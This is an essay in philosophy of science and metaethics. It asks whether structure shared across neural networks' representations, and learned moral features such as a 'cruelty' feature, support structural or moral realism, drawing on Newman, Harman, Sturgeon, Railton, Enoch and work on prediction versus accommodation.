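Lyon lies west of Geneva, and both lie west of Milan, so "lies west of" holds for three ordered pairs: Lyon and Geneva, Lyon and Milan, and Geneva and Milan. In set theory, any set of ordered pairs is a relation. The pairs teaspoon and cathedral, teaspoon and Moon, and cathedral and Moon therefore form a relation with exactly the same structure as "lies west of" among the three cities. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and a relation can include or leave out each pair. That makes 2⁹, or 512, relations on any three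 things, and together they have every structure that such a relation can have.

Suppose someone claims that three unobservable things stand in *some* relation with the structure of "lies west of". Any three things do, so we learn only that there are at least three unobservable things. As William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman put it in 1985, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery!" Cardinality is the number of things in a collection.

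Newman's objection can be extended to whole theories. One way to state a theory's structure is to replace each term for something unobservable with a variable, so that "electrons leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "there is some kind of thing that leaves tracks in cloud chambers". If a theory is consistent and right about everything observable, its structural version is automatically true, provided the world contains enough things. Believing in the structure therefore adds almost nothing to van Fraassen's belief that a theory is right about what people can observe. Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* develops this conclusion in detail. Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* defends Russell, arguing that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative and that they may be the most we can hope for. Even so, anyone who means a particular relation has to say which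 one, which goes beyond describing its structure.

Newman's objection mostly does not apply to the comparison of two networks, because researchers give both networks the same labelled inputs. They claim that Lyon's neighbours in one network are also its neighbours in the other, not just that some five cities in one are arranged like some five cities in the other. This claim can easily be false, and researchers can shuffle the inputs to see how often it would be true by chance.

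The objection returns when a realist moves from claims about the networks to claims about the world. If the realist claims only that the networks' shared pattern matches some relation among real towns, the claim is true of any pattern, because the relation could be defined by listing the towns that the networks group together. The realist has to name a relation, such as distance in kilometres, and then check whether the pattern matches it.

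### Maps that fit anything

Comparisons between networks can also become trivial if researchers allow too flexible a translation from one to the other. In an invented example, network A represents Lyon as (1, 2) and Kyoto as (3, 1), and network B represents them as (5, 0) and (0, 7). The linear map that turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*x* + 3*y*, 2.8*x* − 1.4*y*) takes A's vectors to B's. The match is trivial because some linear map would take A's two vectors to any two vectors in B. Testing the map requires a third city. If A represents Geneva as (2, 2), the map predicts (4, 2.8) in B, and B's actual vector may be far from that.

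The same happens on a larger scale whenever a network's vectors have at least as many entries as there are inputs and no input's vector is a linear combination of the others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites a proof by Kornblith and colleagues that a measure that ignores every reversible linear change cannot tell two such networks apart. Llama-2's vectors have at least 4,096 entries and the standard test has 1,024 captioned images, so an unrestricted linear map could match its representations to almost anything. Neighbour overlap and CKA avoid this problem because they don't allow arbitrary linear maps.

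Nonlinear maps are even more permissive. To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers can translate its hidden state into the algorithm's variables, swap in the value that one variable would have for a different input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They usually allow only linear translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm.

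Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a flexible enough translation, language models with random parameters passed the test 100 per cent of the time, although they could not do the task. As training went on, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score. The simplicity of the translation therefore provides information that the score alone does not, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be.

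### Which differences to ignore

Temperature raises the same question in a simpler form. Ramidi and Scharp point out that a day at 10 °C seems twice as hot as one at 5 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same days are at 50 and 41 degrees. The first day is hotter on both scales, but "twice as hot" holds only in Celsius. A claim is about the weather rather than the choice of scale only if it stays true when the scale changes.

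*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* asks researchers to make this explicit for networks. They should state which changes to a representation count as mere redescription (mathematicians call a suitable set of such changes a *group*), what object they are studying, how they extract it, and what they assert about it. The truth of the Platonic hypothesis depends mostly on the choice of group:

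| Changes that count as redescription | What they leave alone | Convergence in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| All reversible linear changes, and shifts | Which inputs lie on one line or plane | Nearly automatic on a small sample |
| Rotations, shifts and uniform scaling | Angles and neighbours | May or may not occur |
| Rotations and shifts only | Exact distances | Generally impossible for models that differ in width and objective |

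Existing tests mostly fall in the middle row because of the similarity measures they use, not because researchers argued that these are the right differences to ignore.

A model's design rules out some relations on principle as part of the shared structure, which is more than Newman's opponents could do for physics, but many relations remain. In an attention head, each token has a *query* vector and each earlier token has a *key* vector, and in the basic design only their inner product affects the output. A query of (2, 1) and a key of (3, 4) give 6 + 4 = 10. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key would change these vectors to (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), but their product would still be 10. The model would behave exactly as before, but the angles between its keys would change, so those angles aren't facts about what the model computes.

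### Choosing the relation

One reply to Newman is to count only *natural* relations, those that mark real similarities or causes. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi defended a version of this reply in 2006. Distance would qualify, but the list about the teaspoon would not. Demopoulos objected that scientific theories can make significant claims about unnatural relations too. It is also hard to say what makes a relation natural. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate this with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Grue" seems contrived to us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" could define "green" only by mentioning a date, and would find "green" contrived.

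Independent measurement is a better guide than intuition. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues that compared the chemistry of thousands of substances with the words people use for their smells, such as "citrus" and "woody". Chemically similar substances tended to have similar descriptions, and a program given only the chemistry predicted the categories of description with an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8. Nobody had derived the chemical relations from the words, so the two might not have matched. Maps allow the same kind of check for the names of towns.

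Another option is to specify the relation that makes inputs neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that networks share a table of which objects have which attributes. Each input has a few attributes, and a model's vector for it is roughly the sum of their directions, with weights that depend on the model. Inputs with many attributes in common are then close together in any good model, while longer distances vary between models. This would explain why neighbours match across models more than overall geometry does. Features from sparse autoencoders often matched across models better than the raw vectors did, which supports the proposal. However, the autoencoders' lists of attributes change with the size of the dictionary, and every model's table could include an attribute, such as "unlucky", that corresponds to nothing real.

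Some philosophers of mind require that the structure be usable. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes their view that brain states represent things through "exploitable structural similarities" with those things. A street map has such a similarity to a town, because someone can use it to find the station. For networks, this means testing whether a model's behaviour depends on the shared relations, just as steering tests whether it depends on a single direction. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that such causal tests are convincing only when the translation is simple.

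Success with new cases is the hardest requirement to meet by accident. Aho and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp review, simulated how children might match new words to new pictures. The program was given some known pairs and had to choose between two ways of pairing two new words with two new pictures, using only how similar each was to the known concepts. It chose correctly roughly 80 per cent of the time with about 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent of the time with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The list about the teaspoon, the cathedral and the Moon can't be used to make such predictions, because it implies nothing about where a fourth object belongs.

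### Care, fairness and loyalty

Suppose the only moral structure that models shared was the relations among Care, Fairness and Loyalty. Three concepts have only three distances between them, so two unrelated models would agree about which pair is closest one time in three. Models would have to agree about many finer concepts before their agreement meant much.

Detailed agreement between networks would not show that a concept refers to something real either. Ramidi and Scharp note that the word for a dragon lies near the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese representations, and they expect pictures of dragons to be arranged similarly. Readers and painters have kept these relations stable for centuries although dragons don't exist. A moral sceptic can say that people could likewise keep the relations among concepts such as Care and Loyalty stable even if there are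 no moral facts.

To show something about moral properties, the relations would have to hold among acts and their consequences, not just among words. For example, people who are deliberately hurt tend to fear and avoid whoever hurt them, people who cheat their partners tend to lose them, and a betrayal requires earlier trust. If models shared these relations, and hospital records or broken contracts confirmed them, that would be good evidence that the models' moral concepts track real patterns in how people treat one another. A moral naturalist could argue that cruelty and unfairness consist in such patterns.

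Two models can have identical tables of similarities between wrongs and still rank those wrongs differently, because the tables leave out the relation that matters most to ethics, one consideration outweighing another. The distance between Care and Loyalty is the same in both directions, but if cruelty is worse than disloyalty, disloyalty is not worse than cruelty. Researchers would need to find out separately how each model represents outweighing.

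Other shared relations may reflect only how people talk. Most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied place Fairness nearer to Authority than to Care, perhaps only because reports about courts and police mention both. Even if networks trained on the writings of different societies all shared this arrangement, the cause could be a shared human psychology rather than a moral fact.

A structural realist about ethics might also appeal to history, as Worrall did. Writers have explained the wrongness of torture by God's commands, by the victim's suffering and by the victim's rights. All three explanations preserve the comparison that hurting someone for amusement is worse than hurting them to save their life. One could believe the comparison and suspend judgment about what wrongness is. Stemeroff (2022) notes that in arguments of this kind, the retained structure must show that the successive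 theories represent the same reality, or else it may be only what Stathis Psillos called "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Fresnel's formulas meet this condition because anyone can measure the light that glass reflects. Moral theorists usually start from the comparison about torture and reject theories that contradict it, so its survival is weaker evidence.

### Human conditions

Ramidi and Scharp suggest that shared structure may reflect human brains and life on Earth because of how people make the data. Ordinary photographs record only the light people can see, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, and compression programs discard detail that people seldom notice. Sound engineers choose recording rates to suit human ears. In their explanation, words and pixels occur together in certain patterns because the things they depict occur together in human experience. Some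 of the structure might be common to all intelligences, and some might hold everywhere on Earth but nowhere else.

Some evidence suggests that part of the shared structure extends beyond humans. Cichy and colleagues showed people 92 pictures of objects and compared their brain activity with recordings from macaques that saw the same pictures. The similarity patterns of the two species correlated at around 66 to 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared. But people and macaques are both primates with similar eyes, so this is weak evidence about minds in general. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing more cultures and species, and training networks on simulated worlds whose structure the researchers already know.

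Moral concepts probably depend more on human conditions than spatial ones do. Any creature that travels across the Earth can use distances between places, but Care matters to creatures that can be hurt and that raise helpless young, and Loyalty matters to creatures that live in competing groups. A naturalist who thinks cruelty consists in making others suffer can accept this dependence, since there can be no cruelty where nothing suffers. But it is a problem for realists who think moral truths bind every rational being. They would need evidence that minds unlike ours arrive at the same moral relations, and networks trained only on human data cannot provide it.

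## Whether moral facts are needed to explain anything

Physicists believe in protons partly because protons explain what they observe. If moral facts explained nothing, we would lack that reason to believe in them, and the success of networks with a cruelty feature would not provide it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised this challenge in 1977, and it applies almost unchanged to neural networks.

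### The proton and the burning cat

*Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of Harman's *The Nature of Morality*, describes someone who rounds a corner, sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight, and sees at once that this is wrong. Harman accepts that this is a kind of observation, because all observation depends on concepts the observer already has. Even seeing a burning cat requires some idea of cats and burning. He also accepts that people test moral principles against such judgments. The principle that saving five lives is better than saving one seems right when a doctor can treat either five accident victims or one, but wrong when the doctor could save five patients only by cutting up a healthy person for organs.

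Ethics differs from science in what we need to assume to explain the observer's thought. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training is part of the explanation, but it is also reasonable to assume that a proton caused the trail. If the training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the thought about the cat, we need to assume that the children are burning it and that the observer has a moral outlook that condemns this, perhaps because of upbringing. Adding that the act really is wrong seems to explain nothing more.

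Harman considers an apparent exception, in which the children burn the cat *because* it is wrong. He replies that their belief that it is wrong explains what they do, and the belief would have the same effect even if it were false.

Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts, because facts that explain no observations directly may still consist of facts that do. Nobody explains what a particular American does by citing the average American, but we have evidence about the average American because we have evidence about individuals. Similarly, physical facts about surfaces, light and eyes may fully explain how we see colours, but we would not infer that nothing is coloured. However, we can define the average American precisely, and we keep mentioning colours because they simplify explanations, as when something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thinks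 that we cannot define wrongness precisely and that mentioning it does not simplify explanations.

The same reasoning applies to a feature that activates when a network reads about the burning cat. The training text contained many descriptions and condemnations of cruelty, and these seem to explain the activation whether or not the condemnations were correct.

### Depravity as a cause

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts explain a great deal. For example, Hitler had millions of people killed because he was morally depraved, and we believe he was depraved because of what he did. His depravity therefore helps explain our belief. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, describes the test behind this reply. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have occurred even if the assumption had been false. By this test Hitler's depravity is relevant,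 because without it he would not have ordered the killings and we would not think him depraved.

The example of the children burning a cat passes the same test. The reasoning relies on *supervenience*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) defines as the principle that moral facts cannot differ unless natural facts also differ. For the children's act not to have been wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as washing the cat, and then the observer would not have condemned them.

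A sceptic will object that this assumes burning cats is wrong. If we instead suppose that the children do the same thing but it is not wrong, the observer would still condemn it. Sturgeon answers that physics fails this version of the test too. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still think a proton had passed. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, moral and physical facts both pass on one reading of the test and both fail on the other, so Harman has found no special problem for ethics.

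This is a good reply to the test, but the two cases still differ. Physicists who doubt their theory of vapour trails can look for protons with instruments that rest on other assumptions, much as Perrin checked his count of molecules in thirteen ways. Someone who doubts that burning cats is wrong has little to check that judgment against except other people's moral judgments.

Sturgeon's test is also too easy for a network to pass. If the children had washed the cat, the text would have been different and the cruelty feature would not have activated. But a feature that responded only to a writer's disapproval would not have activated either, because the writer would have had nothing to disapprove of.

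### Unjust societies and human needs

The case for moral explanations would be stronger if some of them did not depend on anyone's moral opinions. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) begins with a nonmoral explanation, that a roof collapsed under snow because its rafters were two inches by six when they ought to have been two by eight. The word "ought" is informative here because builders want roofs to stand and snow brings down the ones that are too weak.

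Railton similarly holds that an arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone were fully informed. A society that neglects some group's interests departs from this standard and has a potential for unrest, even if all its members believe it is just. Its authorities may lose control, and people may become alienated, before anyone's opinion changes. The neglect then helps explain why the group comes to think the society is unjust.

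This potential may remain hidden for a long time, because the neglected group may be scattered, weak or afraid. Railton notes that plantation slavery in the Americas lasted for hundreds of years. He expects moral norms to approach the standard soonest where people have similar interests and almost anyone could harm anyone else. His examples are the prohibitions on aggression, theft and broken promises. Where power is very unequal, as under slavery or caste, he expects them to do so later or less reliably.

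Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, compares moral knowledge with science more directly. Boyd defines moral goodness as a cluster of goods that people need, such as friendship, cooperation and control over their own lives, together with whatever holds the cluster together, such as mutual respect and political democracy. In moderation, these goods support one another. Boyd argues that observation plays the same part in ethics as in science, and by observation he means the ordinary study of how people live. Political changes can serve as experiments. In Boyd's example, people could see how wrong slavery was only after they had learned from the first limited democracies. The account requires early moral beliefs to have been close enough to the truth for later experience to improve them, as scientific realists suppose of early theories.

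Both accounts make claims that historians could check. But a sceptic can agree that neglecting people's interests leads to unrest and still deny that injustice consists in this neglect. Observing unrest does not establish that identity, which Railton and Boyd defend as part of a larger theory.

### Whether natural facts do all the work

Philosophers who accept moral explanations but deny that moral terms can be defined in non-moral ones are often called Cornell realists. Cline lists their examples, including "Honesty engenders trust" and "Racial oppression caused political instability and social protest in apartheid South Africa". Brian Leiter objects that people trust those they perceive as honest, and that citing Hitler's depravity only restates what we wanted to explain. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a person's rudeness causes nothing that isn't already caused by the facts that make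 the person rude.

Sturgeon answers that Thomson's argument would eliminate too much. A strand of DNA also consists of atoms, and the atoms do everything the DNA does, yet biologists are right to believe in DNA. Railton makes a similar point about valence, which governs how atoms combine. Physicists explained valence by the structure of the atom, which made chemists' explanations more credible.

Cline raises a different difficulty that matters for cruelty. *Thick* concepts such as *cruel*, *honest* and *lewd* seem to both describe and evaluate, whereas *thin* ones such as *good* and *wrong* only evaluate. Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation is not part of a thick word's meaning, and that speakers convey it because they share certain attitudes. Suppose one person calls a stage show lewd and another says it isn't, because nobody undresses. They disagree about the show, but neither has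 questioned whether lewdness is bad. A third person can say without contradiction that, whether or not the show is lewd, it is not bad in any such way.

If "cruel" works like "lewd", then "The prisoners feared the guard because he was cruel" can be a true explanation without mentioning a moral fact. It means that the guard liked hurting people, which a moral sceptic could accept. Explanations that use thin words such as "good" avoid this problem, but Cline finds them poor. "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" explains less than "Mother Teresa's selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize", because there are many ways to be good and few of them win prizes. Cornell realists can keep the better explanations by identifying moral properties with descriptive ones, but then they give up what distinguishes their position.

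Cline assumes Väyrynen's account without fully defending it, and "cruel" may be a harder case for it than "lewd". Calling an act cruel but in no way bad sounds much stranger than calling a show lewd but in no way bad. Still, the argument shows that finding a cruelty feature that explains a network's behaviour would not by itself show that any moral fact explains anything.

Sinclair argues that moral explanations also cannot settle the dispute between expressivists and their opponents. Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes, but they too can say that Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved.

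### Facts needed for deciding what to do

Harman noted that although nobody perceives the number 12, observation supports mathematics indirectly, because physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe. He could find no such role for moral principles. David Enoch proposes that moral facts could be indispensable to something other than explanation. His *Taking morality seriously* (2013) defends moral truths, such as that we should not humiliate other people. He calls his view Robust Realism, and McPherson and Plunkett summarise it as the claim that such facts do not depend on anyone's psychology or reduce to facts of any other kind.

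His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We are justified in believing in things that we cannot do without when we explain the world, such as electrons.
2. This is because explaining the world is a project we cannot reasonably give up.
3. Deliberating, or working out what to do, is also a project we cannot reasonably give up.
4. We cannot deliberate without assuming that there are truths about what we should do.
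5. So we are justified in believing in such truths.

The fourth step is plausible from the point of view of someone making a moral decision. A person deciding whether to report a friend's crime is trying to find the right answer, and would think it odd to be told that every choice is equally correct.

Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, argues against the analogy. We infer that electrons exist because they are part of the best explanation of what we observe, and Worsnip holds that nothing in deliberation plays the role of this inference. McPherson and Plunkett question whether needing a method for some project justifies us in trusting its results. A sailor lost at sea might be unable to keep rowing without believing that land is near, but this need is not evidence of land. Enoch would say that a person can stop rowing but can't stop deliberating.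 This makes the need for normative truths harder to escape, though it is less clear that it makes them more likely to exist.

Mary Leng also objects that the argument uses an openly normative premise, which a sceptic would not accept. Enoch replies to Leng and to Alan Baker in *Indispensability Arguments in Metaethics*, where he says the argument need not rely on W.V. Quine's holism, the view that evidence supports or undermines a theory as a whole.

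Even if Enoch is right, his argument does not help anyone infer moral facts from the success of neural networks. If moral facts explain nothing, no feature of a network varies because of them, so none tracks them. A network might still agree with the moral truth, for instance because it learned from people who knew it, but then the realist would have to explain how those people came to know it.

### Three things a moral feature could track

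A feature that separates cruel acts from others could be tracking any of three things:

- a moral property, such as the wrongness of the act;
- a natural property beneath it, such as the deliberate infliction of suffering;
- people's moral opinions, such as whether writers would condemn the act.

Call these hypotheses *M*, *N* and *O*, and let *R* be the discovery that a hundred separately trained networks have the feature. In ordinary training text, the three usually occur together. When someone burns a cat for fun, the cat suffers, writers condemn the act and, if moral realists are right, it is wrong. The feature would therefore recur about equally often whichever of the three it tracked. For each hypothesis *H*, Bayes's theorem gives

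P(*H*|*R*) = P(*R*|*H*)P(*H*) / [P(*R*|*M*)P(*M*) + P(*R*|*N*)P(*N*) + P(*R*|*O*)P(*O*)]

If P(*R*|*M*), P(*R*|*N*) and P(*R*|*O*) are equal, they cancel in Bayes' theorem. The prior probabilities of the three hypotheses add up to 1, so P(*H*|*R*) = P(*H*) for each hypothesis *H*, and the discovery does not change the probability of any of them.

Other results can make a difference. Suppose researchers find that the feature stays active on accounts of suffering that their writers praise, and that this is four times as probable on *M* or *N* as on *O*. With invented starting probabilities, the figures would be:

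| Hypothesis | Before | After recurrence (0.9 on each) | After the further result (0.8, 0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M*: wrongness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| *N*: deliberate suffering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| *O*: people's opinions | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The further result counts against the hypothesis that the feature tracks opinion, but *N* is still two and a half times as probable as *M*. Recurrence is still evidence against a possibility that the table omits, that the feature is a quirk of one network. The likelihoods would also differ if the networks had learned from societies with very different opinions, since a feature that tracked opinion should then recur less often.

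No experiment on networks could distinguish *M* from the right version of *N*. By supervenience, whether an act is wrong cannot change unless some natural fact about it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar pair of properties, having three sides and having three angles. Every figure that has one has the other, so no test could show that a triangle-recognising program detects the sides rather than the angles. Some philosophers say these are a single property. If wrongness and some natural property are related in the same way, a feature that tracks one tracks the other, and *M* and *N* are not rivals.

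We would still need to know which natural property that is. In Harman's hospital example, a feature that tracked the total satisfaction of people's interests would count in favour of cutting up the patient in Room 306, since five people would live and one would die. A feature that tracked the use of one person as a supply of organs for others would count against it. Researchers might establish which of these features a network has, but they would need a moral theory to decide which one tracks wrongness.

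### How far moral features help to predict people

The experiments so far measure success against human opinion. Yu and colleagues' steering directions changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, a questionnaire about general values and a question about political ideology. The changes followed a pattern known from people, in which those more concerned with Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity tend to be more conservative. In four of the models, steering with only the ten sparse-autoencoder features closest to each direction worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. Moderate steering did not noticeably reduce scores on a general knowledge test, so it was not simply damaging the models.

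These results show that the features connect one set of opinions with another as people do. We would expect this if the features track opinion, though the other hypotheses do not rule it out. Steering also changes what a model says, which is different from making its predictions about people more accurate. To test whether a feature improves accuracy, researchers would have to ask a model to predict particular people's answers with and without the feature.

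Liga and colleagues came closer to this test when they disabled ten attention heads, which weakened the model's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in the ethics benchmark. Because people had decided which conduct was acceptable, this result shows that the heads help the model match human verdicts. But disabling them would have had the same effect whether they carried information about the victims' suffering or about what people say of such acts.

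There is some evidence for natural properties. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, Yu and colleagues found that the features for Care fell into separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. Both are conditions of the victim, not judgments of anyone's conduct. A language model proposed these names and people checked them, but a name may still not match what a feature responds to.

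One experiment with moral dilemmas leaves open whether a network represents what is right when people disagree. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas for each of the 15 possible pairs of moral foundations and concluded that the model represents the tension between the two foundations, not a settled judgment. But the experiment was not designed to find a settled judgment. The probes learned to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, and nothing in their training indicated which side of a dilemma was right. In addition, a language model wrote the dilemmas, starting from examples written by hand, so the test material reflected what another model had learned from human writing.

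Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, predicts behaviour instead of opinions. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did. This shows that a language model can learn a great deal about how people decide, including, in principle, how their moral views affect their decisions. But the training rewarded Centaur for predicting people's choices, whether or not those choices were wise. If participants had wrongly believed that some option was fair, a model that predicted the choices they made because of that mistake would have scored higher than one that predicted the choices they would have made without it.

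### When wrong and thought wrong come apart

Whether a prediction uses what is wrong or what people think is wrong matters only where the two differ. These invented cases compare opinion with the natural property in *N*:

| Case | Deliberate infliction of suffering? | Condemned by most writers of the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Boys burn a cat for fun | Yes | Yes |
| A captain in 1780 has a drunken sailor flogged | Yes | No |
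| Two people of different castes share a meal | No | Yes |
| A woman returns a lost purse | No | No |

A model that predicted only condemnation would correctly predict that the newspapers would not protest the flogging, but it might fail to predict that the sailor deserts at the next port. A model that represented only suffering would predict the desertion, but not that the diners' neighbours would shun them. A network needs to represent both to predict people well in general, because jurors, voters and neighbours act largely on their opinions, whereas victims also act on their pain.

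Railton's society, which everyone believes to be just, is a larger case of the same kind. A network that learned only from the society's newspapers and sermons would predict calm, but one that also learned from records of hunger, illness and unpaid labour might predict trouble, even though nobody had yet called the society unjust. If that prediction came true, it would show that the network was using something other than moral opinion, so this test is more informative than agreement with a questionnaire.

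It is much harder to find a prediction that also needs the moral fact. Let *B* be some behaviour, such as a revolt. Once a network has all the relevant natural facts and opinions, whether the arrangement is wrong should change no prediction:

P(*B* | natural facts, opinions, wrongness) = P(*B* | natural facts, opinions)

Wrongness supervenes on natural facts, so even if moral realism is correct, knowing what is wrong would not improve the predictions of someone who knew every natural fact. Similarly, DNA adds nothing for someone who knows the position of every atom in a cell. Sturgeon's reply therefore applies here too. No network knows all the natural facts, and a compact summary can predict better than an incomplete list of details. If networks grouped serfdom, caste and debt bondage under one feature, and that feature predicted revolts better than separate features for land, wages and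 law, the grouping would be useful, as valence is to chemists. A realist could call that feature injustice, but a sceptic could call it the neglect of people's interests, predict revolts equally well with it, and still deny that serfdom is unjust.

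## What would count as novel predictive success for a learned moral concept

Predicting a revolt that nobody has yet reported is a more impressive success than matching people's answers to a questionnaire. Scientific realists similarly distinguish *novel success*, on evidence that played no part in building or selecting a theory, from *accommodation*, on evidence that scientists built or selected the theory to fit. They give novel success the most weight. Collins (1994), in *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation*, notes that some philosophers base their entire defence of realism on the claim that nothing else adequately explains the success of theories, especially their correct novel predictions.

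### Why novelty matters

A scientist who keeps adjusting a theory to fit the data will end up with one that fits, whether or not it is true, but nobody can adjust a theory to fit data that do not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Only the second person has given us a reason to trust the forecast of the last toss. A guesser would get 99 tosses right less than once in 10²⁹ attempts, so this person probably has a reliable method.

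Philosophers have long disagreed about whether novelty matters in itself. According to *State of the field*, Leibniz, William Whewell and Pierre Duhem thought that predicting data was better than accommodating them, other things being equal, while John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes did not. Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground deserves the credit. Colin Howson showed that accommodated data can also strongly support a hypothesis. If we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 300 are black, we infer that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis to fit the draws, but they support it very well because we already know how random draws behave.

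### Three accounts of novelty

For Imre Lakatos, a fact is novel if nobody knew it when scientists constructed the theory. The bright spot in the shadow of a disc was novel for Fresnel's theory of light, and the bending of starlight by the Sun was novel for Einstein's general relativity. But this account makes the strength of evidence depend on when it was discovered. Astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory did not fully explain the rotation of Mercury's orbit. General relativity explained the remainder, and the age of the observations does not seem to make that less impressive.

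Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if scientists did not use it to construct the theory, and John Worrall later developed this idea. Mercury's orbit then counts as novel evidence for general relativity, since on Zahar's reading Einstein did not use it. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions should not affect how well the evidence supports the theory. The objection has less force for a neural network, because its training data are files rather than a state of mind, though outsiders often cannot see those files.

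Alan Musgrave held that a fact is novel for a theory if the best available rival does not imply it. Mercury's orbit qualifies again, because Newtonian mechanics predicts it incorrectly. This is the hardest standard for a cruelty feature to meet. If a model anticipated an opinion that nobody held when its training data ended, the result would be novel for Lakatos and Zahar, but not for Musgrave if someone could have predicted it by extending existing trends in opinion.

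### A tissue classifier at two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti ask whether networks ever make novel predictions. Engineers call any output a prediction, but they use a definition close to Zahar's, on which a correct output is a prediction only if training did not select the network to give that output for that input. Otherwise it is an accommodation. They argue that even a correct answer about an unseen input may be an accommodation, because training selects a network for the patterns it picks up, and a new input may contain the same patterns.

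To illustrate this, they trained an image classifier to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small patches of tissue from one Dutch hospital. Its AUC was 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. The small drop suggests that the network had learned something about both cancer and the first hospital's stains. In Pizzochero and Ratti's terms, its correct answers about new slides from the first hospital are accommodations. Those about the second hospital are mixed, because its patches share the signs of cancer with the training data but not the stains. A correct answer about an input that shared no patterns with the training data would be luck.

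They measure where an output falls between the two extremes with a *prediction score*. Let *z*(*x*) be the network's representation of input *x*, scaled to length one, and let *x*₁ to *x*ₖ be the *k* training inputs whose representations are nearest to it. Then

*S* = (1/√2) × (1/*k*) Σⱼ ‖*z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*ⱼ)‖

A score of 0 means the new input coincides with training inputs in the network's representation. A score of 1 means it is at right angles to all of them, which is as far away as this network's vectors can be. With *k* = 10, the correct answers at the second hospital had a median score of 0.11, an angle of about 9 degrees, and nine in ten scored below 0.21. The wrong answers had a median of 0.19. Among correct answers, the network's confidence fell as the score rose (rank correlation −0.85).

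Pizzochero and Ratti found a similar pattern in ESM-2, Meta's protein model with 650 million parameters. They took 300 proteins that curators had added to a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, and hid 15 per cent of the amino acids in each. The 5,583 hidden amino acids that ESM-2 predicted correctly had a median score of 0.17, and none scored above 0.43. They conclude that most successful outputs of such models lean strongly towards accommodation.

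The score may exaggerate this. It measures distance in the network's own representation, and training a classifier pushes inputs of the same class together. A network that recognises cancer under an unfamiliar stain will tend to place the patch among the cancerous training patches because it has recognised the cancer. Correct and confident answers would then get low scores however novel the input was. The median score was almost the same for correct answers on the first hospital's unseen slides as on the second hospital's slides, which fits this suspicion. Pizzochero and Ratti read this as a sign that both are accommodations, but the score may be insensitive to the change of stain.

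### A dilemma for the no-miracles argument

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel infer from a network's empirical success that it contains quasi-representations. Pizzochero and Ratti pose a dilemma for this argument, which depends on what "success" means:

- If it means novel prediction in the strict sense, networks almost never succeed, so the premise that accurate networks probably succeed is false.
- If it means correct answers under changed conditions, networks do succeed, but mostly by accommodation. Training then explains the success, and no miracle needs explaining.

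A defender can reply that training explains less than the second option assumes, just as it did for the network that sorted stars and moons by position. Selection at the first hospital explains why the classifier does well there, but not why it learned a pattern that also works at the second. Its success at the second hospital is evidence that it responds to cancer, because that success is much more probable if it does than if it responds to the stain. Howson's urn likewise shows that a hypothesis can gain strong support without any pure prediction.

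Pizzochero and Ratti accept much of this. They hold that a network's success outside the conditions it was trained for justifies confidence in it and is the best basis for a no-miracles argument. They still object that this makes the argument less dramatic. That seems tolerable, because a realist needs only a large difference in probability between the two hypotheses.

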